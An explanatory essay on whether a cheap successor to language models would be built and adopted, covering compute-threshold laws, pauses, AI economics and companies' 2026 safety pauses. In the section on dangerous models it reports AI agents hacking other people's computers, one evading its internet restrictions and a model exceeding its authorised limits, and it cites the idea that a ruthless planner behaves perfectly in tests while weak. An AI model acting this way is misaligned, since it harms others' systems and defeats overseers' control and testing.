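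Some people hope that the public will see early versions that still learn badly, because watching a system teach itself might convince people of the danger more effectively than an argument could. But an AI worker that needs 500 corrections where a person needs five is almost useless, so companies might not release one. If every copy could learn from the same 500 corrections, the system would be worth more, and a company might sell it while it still learned slowly. How much warning people get may therefore depend on how well the copies can share what they learn.

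Gradual progress can still be fast or dangerous. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher known for expecting a fairly gradual change, said in September 2026 that he saw "meaningful risk" of losing control of AI in the very near term, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026). The commenter who opposed Byrnes expects the change to take between six months and a few years, with some chance of a decade. The shorter end overlaps with Byrnes's range. They disagree more about whether people will see powerful AI of a similar kind beforehand, which would greatly affect how well prepared people are.

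### Why rules based on computing power could miss it

Laws on advanced AI often apply only above a certain amount of training computation. Developers can estimate this amount before training starts, and for language models it roughly predicts the model's capability. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ operations. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, adopted in 2025, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations. Its heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

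Byrnes guesses that training the successor would take about $2\times10^{22}$ operations, which is 500 times below the European threshold and 5,000 times below the Californian one. It would take ten H100 chips, each doing $10^{15}$ operations a second, about 32 years to reach the European threshold of $10^{25}$. The group that built the successor might also have too little revenue to meet California's revenue test.

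The European Commission can designate a model below the threshold if it is as capable as those above it. However, the Act doesn't apply to research and development before a model goes on the market. If Byrnes is right that superintelligence would come before any product, the Commission couldn't use that power in time.

Lowering the thresholds wouldn't help much. Ten H100s could pass $10^{22}$ operations in 12 days, so a law that covered every run of that size would apply to a huge number of harmless projects. Byrnes expects that tens of thousands of groups around the world could train the successor once the method was known.

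The existing thresholds would be more useful if early versions were inefficient. A system that needed 1,000 times Byrnes's figure would take $2\times10^{25}$ operations, which is above the European threshold but below the Californian one. So people who expect a gradual arrival have a better reason to support these rules than Byrnes does. But the rules would cover only the inefficient early versions, and each improvement in efficiency would bring the successor closer to falling outside them.

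### Whether a pause could backfire

In 2023, the Future of Life Institute called for a pause in giant AI experiments. Byrnes wants transformative AI to come later, but he argued in *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective* that such a pause could bring it sooner. He thought a pause would probably help if language models were the route to transformative AI, might help if the route was something close to them, and would probably be counterproductive otherwise. In that last case, transformative AI would need a better algorithm but no more computing power than already exists. Companies that couldn't train larger models would put more effort into finding better algorithms, and they might find the dangerous one.

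A good reply is that research on algorithms needs a lot of computing power too. Cunningham and colleagues note that progress in algorithms has historically depended on continued growth in computing power. They cite an estimate that pretraining algorithms improved 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. A pause might therefore slow both kinds of progress. Another estimate is that in 2024 OpenAI used only 10% of its research computing power on final training runs and 90% on experiments. Cancelling every final run and using that computing power for experiments would have given them only 11% more.

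The reply is less convincing when applied to the successor that Byrnes fears, because these estimates are based on language models. He thinks the research that matters uses toy models, which a limit on giant training runs wouldn't affect. A pause could still free up people and money, though not much computing power. Nobody knows how many researchers would move to other approaches, or whether they would find anything.

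Whether a pause is wise therefore depends partly on how likely language models are to lead to transformative AI. Suppose a pause would delay the danger by two years if it comes from language models, but bring it forward by one year if it comes from something else. On average, the pause would gain time only if the chance that the danger comes from language models is above one in three. Byrnes puts that chance well below one in three, while most safety researchers put it well above, so they can agree on what a pause would do in each case and still disagree on whether to have one.

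Byrnes would rather slow progress on algorithms. He asks researchers not to publish ideas that could lead to transformative AI, and asks their managers not to base pay or promotion on publications. He points out that SpaceX publishes far less than AI companies do. He doubts that this would gain much time, but says he has no better ideas. Secrecy would also have a drawback if the change turned out to be gradual, because it would hide weak early versions that everyone else could have taken as a warning.

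## What would drive companies to build and adopt it

Under a pause or a policy of secrecy, people would have to give up money that somebody else might make. The fourth claim, that people adopt the successor anyway, depends largely on how much money that is and how many people would have to turn it down.

### One per cent of the world's wages

The International Labour Organization's *World Employment and Social Outlook* (2025) estimates that labour income, including that of the self-employed, was 52.4% of world output in 2024. World output in 2025 was $118.35 trillion, according to FRED's *Gross Domestic Product for World (NYGDPMKTPCDWLD)*, which republishes World Bank data. At that share, labour income is about $62 trillion a year, and 1% of it is about $620 billion.

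Alphabet (which owns Google), Amazon, Meta and Microsoft spend the most on AI data centres. Their capital spending came to $410 billion in 2025, according to a Wall Street Journal count cited in Mint's *Big tech strikes gold with AI, but at a steep cost*. They expect to spend close to $750 billion in 2026, according to Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026). One percent of the world's wages would have paid for their 2025 capital spending one and a half times over, and would pay for about five-sixths of what they expect to spend in 2026.

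The $620 billion is approximate, because the labour organisation's figure adjusts for price differences between countries and the World Bank's doesn't. But the share is similar in the United States. *A new low for American workers* (Crosby, 2026) reports that it fell to 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since records began in 1947.

Wages are what buyers could save, which is more than a seller could charge. Suppose data-centre hardware lasts five years and investors want a 10% annual return. An amount $K$ spent on hardware then has to bring in

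$$R=\frac{0.1K}{1-1.1^{-5}}\approx 0.264K$$

in each of those years. One year's spending of $750 billion would need about $198 billion a year. If the companies kept spending at that rate, they would soon have five years' worth of hardware in use and would need about $990 billion a year, before paying for electricity or staff. And if customers paid AI a quarter of the wage for any work it took over, AI would have to do work that now earns people about $4 trillion, or 6.4% of the world's wages.

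Advertising and ordinary cloud services will supply some of that money, but 6.4% is a lot for today's technology. The labour organisation estimates that 7.5% of workers are in occupations where generative AI could automate most tasks. These jobs are often skilled and well paid, but AI would have to take over a large part of them to earn back spending on this scale. The companies therefore have a reason to want a system that can do more kinds of work than language models can, even if language models keep improving.

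It is less clear whether the developer of a successor would get rich. If tens of thousands of groups could train one, as Byrnes expects, competition would push its price down towards the cost of running it. Most of the $620 billion would then go to the businesses that used it. This would weaken the incentive to develop a successor but strengthen the incentive to adopt one.

### Paying for a system that learns the job

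Laboratories currently teach language models a job by building practice versions of it. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026), written for the research firm SemiAnalysis, describes the market for these practice environments. More than 35 companies sell them. A working copy of a website, such as a food-delivery site, often costs about $20,000, and OpenAI has bought hundreds. For specialised work, laboratories also hire doctors, lawyers and accountants, usually for at least three months, to design tasks, write model answers and decide how to score attempts.

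For common tasks this is cheap. Five hundred websites at $20,000 each would cost $10 million, and a laboratory can reuse them to train later models. The expense is harder to recover for tasks that few people do. Suppose preparing the training for one task costs $100,000, and automating the task saves employers $500 a year per worker. The training would pay for itself in about a week if 10,000 people do the task, but would take 67 years if only three do.

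A system that learned on the job would have almost no such cost for each task. How much more buyers would pay for it depends on whether most jobs are full of tasks specific to one workplace, as Dwarkesh Patel thinks. If most valuable work instead consists of tasks shared by thousands of people, developers can keep training language models in new environments, and such a system would offer much less.

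Some buyers would also see a drawback in a system that keeps learning. A hospital that tested one in January would have a different system by June and might have to test it again. Customers of the programming tool Cursor already accept a model that changes as often as every five hours, but a bad code suggestion is easier to undo than a wrong dose of medicine.

### Why agents outsell advisers

The same pressure applies to systems that act. Suppose a clerk spends an hour on each billing dispute, 20 minutes deciding what to do and 40 minutes writing to the customer and correcting the records. A perfect adviser would save the 20 minutes spent deciding. An agent that did the whole job would save 50 minutes if the clerk took 10 to check its work.

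The agent's advantage disappears if its mistakes take too long to fix. If it wrongly closes one account in 50 despite the check, and each mistake takes 30 hours to put right, fixing mistakes adds an average of 36 minutes per dispute. The agent then saves only 14 minutes, and the adviser is the better choice. So businesses have a good reason to prefer advisers while agents are unreliable, but developers can remove that reason by improving the agents.

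Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) also argues that an agent should learn faster than a system that waits for people to decide its next step, because the agent can choose which experiments to run, what to read and what to calculate. If so, a developer would want to build agents even for research meant only to produce advice. This would add to the commercial pressure against Bengio's plan for a system that only answers questions.

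However, some companies lose money when their customers use agents. Kourabi and Patel report that Amazon blocked OpenAI's shopping agent, since an agent that shops for you doesn't look at advertisements. They expect Google, Meta and others to protect their own platforms as far as competition law allows. But Amazon's objection was commercial, and OpenAI was already negotiating for access. A company in Amazon's position would also have no reason to block its own agents.

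### The incumbents' choice

The money a company has spent on language models is gone whether it stays with them or switches to another kind of AI. A sensible company will count that spending as a reason to stay only if the things it bought would be worth more that way.

| Asset | Use to a successor |
|---|---|
| Data centres, power supplies and general-purpose chips | High if it runs on similar hardware |
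| Cloud customers and software that controls what agents may do | High |
| Practice environments and their scoring programs | High, because any system that learns from reward could practise there |
| Human text and records of users' work | High for a system that keeps a language model as a component, lower for one that starts from nothing |
| Staff skilled in training language models | Partial |
| Trained models | Low, unless the successor builds on them |

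Most of the expensive assets are near the top of the table. A successor could even make the chips more useful. If Byrnes is right about how little computing power a successor needs, a data centre with 100,000 large chips could run at least 100,000 human-level AIs, day and night. But an incumbent would lose its protection from competitors, because a vast data centre keeps rivals out only as long as nobody can train a good system without one.

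Steady returns are a stronger reason to stay with language models, and some parts of the business are doing very well. In the third quarter of 2026, Google's cloud revenue more than doubled to $30.7 billion, and Amazon's rose 39% to $46 billion, Business Standard reports. But spending has grown faster than the cash coming in. According to *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım*, an article on a Turkish investors' site, the four companies' operations brought in $498 billion in the first nine months of the year, and they invested $496.7 billion. That left about $1 billion, compared with $144 billion a year earlier.

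The four companies lost about $900 billion in market value on the Thursday after they announced these results, and Alphabet alone fell 13%. Slower growth in Google's search advertising was part of the reason. Alphabet, Amazon and Meta together had spent about $45 billion more than they took in during the quarter, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, citing the Financial Times. Investors had been more selective in April. Alphabet's shares rose and Meta's fell on the same day, after both had raised their budgets, because Alphabet could show that customers were paying for its AI, according to Business Standard's *Alphabet, Amazon outpace Meta in AI race during earnings bonanza*.

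LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* cites a Bank of America estimate that the largest data-centre companies could spend up to $1,163 billion in 2027, about $163 billion more than they would take in. Investors are already nervous even though cloud sales are growing fast, and they would be much less patient if the models stopped improving.

The companies might then look for a cheaper method, as Scott Alexander expects. But an investor who wants a profit next year has little use for a larger training run or a ten-year research project, so the companies might instead cut research and try to earn what they could from the models they had. In that case, smaller groups would take over the search.

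An AI company can keep language models as its main business and still fund work on a successor, or buy the company that finds one. Suppose an executive thinks a $1 billion project has a 2% chance of producing a successor, and that success would bring in 0.1% of the world's wages, or $62 billion a year. The project's expected income would be $1.24 billion a year, which would make it a reasonable bet for a company that already spends over $100 billion a year on capital projects.

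### Money behind the alternatives

Three well-known researchers have raised roughly $5 billion between them to try something other than scaling up language models.

| Company | Led by | Raised | Aim | Earlier result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ineffable Intelligence | David Silver | Over $1 billion, valued at about $5 billion in April 2026 | Superintelligence from experience, without imitating human data | AlphaZero and AlphaProof, made at DeepMind |
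| Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) | Yann LeCun | About $1 billion in March 2026 | World models that predict the results of actions | V-JEPA 2, made at Meta |
| Safe Superintelligence | Ilya Sutskever | About $3 billion by April 2025, at a reported value of $32 billion | Superintelligence, with safety as part of the same research | Nothing public by late 2025 |

The four big companies spend that much in about two and a half days, but it is far more than Byrnes thinks the successor needs. If each chip rents for $3 an hour, his 23-day training run on ten H100s costs about $17,000, so the money would pay for hundreds of thousands of attempts. If he is right, these companies are much more likely to run out of ideas than computing power. In November 2025, Sutskever similarly complained to Dwarkesh Patel that the field had more companies than ideas. He also thought his own company had enough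 computing power for research, because its larger rivals use so much of theirs to serve customers.

None of the three has publicly shown a system that can compete with language models across many subjects, but their founders' earlier work is encouraging in narrower areas. For V-JEPA 2, Assran and colleagues (2025) at Meta trained a network on more than a million hours of video and then on 62 hours of robot recordings. It could then control robot arms in laboratories it had never seen, and it picked up and placed unfamiliar objects in roughly 65% to 80% of attempts. Sixty-two hours is very little practice, which is what a buyer would want from a system that learns on the job, though moving objects is much simpler than running a business.

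The investors think the chance of success is worth paying for, but they need not think success is likely. A fund that expects nine of its ten investments to fail can still do well if the tenth ends up worth 50 times what it paid. Other such bets include Sutton's Oak Lab and Tworek's Core Automation.

When Sutskever and his co-founders started Safe Superintelligence in 2024, they said it would avoid the short-term commercial pressures described above because of its business model, and would release no product before superintelligence. By November 2025 Sutskever was less sure. He told Patel that the company might release its work in stages after all, because people need to see powerful AI to understand it. This reason is partly about safety and may be a good one, but a staged release would still mean an earlier product.

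### What companies did when their models became dangerous

In 2026, several companies slowed down after finding that their own models were breaking into other people's computers. This is some evidence about whether danger would stop anyone from building the successor to language models.

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI spent two weeks without running the reinforcement learning it was using to prepare its latest models for release. It held back its largest planned run until 28 August, as it says in *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had stopped external hacking evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September, another OpenAI agent got around its internet restrictions, and the company announced a much wider pause, covering most training and tool use by its most capable models.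 It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits, according to Reuters in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

Withdrawing a product was expensive for OpenAI, and the timing was awkward. The day after the news about GPT-6.1 Astra, Reuters relayed a report that the company was trying to raise at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Sutskever had predicted this kind of change in his interview with Patel. He thought AI companies would become far more "paranoid" about safety once their systems began to feel powerful, and that fierce competitors would start to cooperate.

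The companies also cooperated to some extent. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the outside evaluators, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. At the end of the month, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on internal controls, external auditors and board oversight.

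A sceptic could look at the same events and conclude that companies gave up very little for long. On 1 September, OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra its first model with "Critical" hacking ability, and two days later it began releasing the model with its most dangerous abilities restricted. It didn't release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Perhaps OpenAI needed only those weeks to fix the fault, or perhaps it couldn't wait any longer. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, suggested that the industry didn't need to slow down, though he pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its models over safety concerns. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

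In February, Anthropic had also weakened its own rules by dropping its promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), in Semafor, reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. If a rival will build the same system a month later, a company that pauses loses its position and delays the danger by only a month. But if every company reasons this way, none will pause in a close race, which is when a pause matters most.

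I think the sceptic is right about the limits of these pauses but wrong to treat them as meaningless. Anthropic paused its riskier training in August even though its new policy no longer required it to pause whenever it lacked safeguards. Companies also have a commercial reason to stop and fix dangerous faults, which can make a model hard to sell. Customers don't want an agent that breaks into other companies' systems, and the company that sells one may have to answer to regulators and courts.

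Companies have less reason to avoid a danger when most of the harm would fall on other people. Suppose a system would earn its developer $100 billion but has a 1% chance of causing a global catastrophe. A company worth $1 trillion can lose at most its own value, so if it considered only its own finances, it would count the risk as an expected loss of $10 billion and go ahead. If the catastrophe destroyed just one year of the world's output, the expected loss to everyone would be nearly $1.2 trillion. The company's executives would be at risk too, which would give them a personal reason to refuse, but only if they believed the 1% estimate. They would find it much easier to doubt if the system had behaved perfectly in every test, as Byrnes expects a ruthless planner to do while it is still weak.

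### Why restraint may not carry over

The restraint of 2026 had a lot to do with how language models are made. Only a handful of companies could train the most capable ones, few enough that six chief executives could meet in one room at the White House. These companies had famous names, large offices and investors to answer to, and their models had misbehaved in public.

Far more groups could build a successor if it were cheap. If each of $n$ groups independently declines to build it with probability $p$, the chance that none of them builds it is $p^n$.

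| Groups able to build it | Chance that each one declines | Chance that all of them decline |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 95% | 74% |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 37% |
| 10,000 | 99.9% | 0.005% |

Real groups wouldn't decide independently, since a frightening accident or a strict law would make all of them more careful at once. Most would also lack the skill or the wish to build such a thing. But the calculation shows why agreement among the largest companies would achieve so much less. Even if each of ten thousand groups were 50 times less likely to go ahead than one of the six, at least one almost certainly would.

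The group that went ahead would also tend to be the one that worried least. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) call this the *unilateralist's curse*. If 100 teams honestly estimate how dangerous a design is, some will guess too high and others too low, and the team with the lowest estimate is the most likely to build it. One capable team's sincere mistake is therefore enough for adoption, even if nobody chooses profit over survival. LeCun believes the kind of system he is building can be safe by design, and Sutskever named his company Safe Superintelligence. None of the three companies in the table of alternatives signed the White House accord.

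Restraint would be easier before the method spreads. At first, perhaps only one group would know how to build the successor, and it could stop the process by itself. It might do so if it belonged to a large laboratory that had been through the incidents of 2026. Keeping the method secret afterwards would be harder, because the group's staff would know that the secret was worth billions, other researchers would know that a solution existed, and by Byrnes's estimate any of them could test an idea for about the price of a used car.

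If the successor needed a data centre and years of expensive development, it would probably come from one of the companies that paused in 2026, or from a company that had to rent computing power from them. Customers, auditors and governments would have time to object. The fourth claim would then depend on whether those companies were still willing to stop when a rival was close behind and the system hadn't yet done anything wrong.
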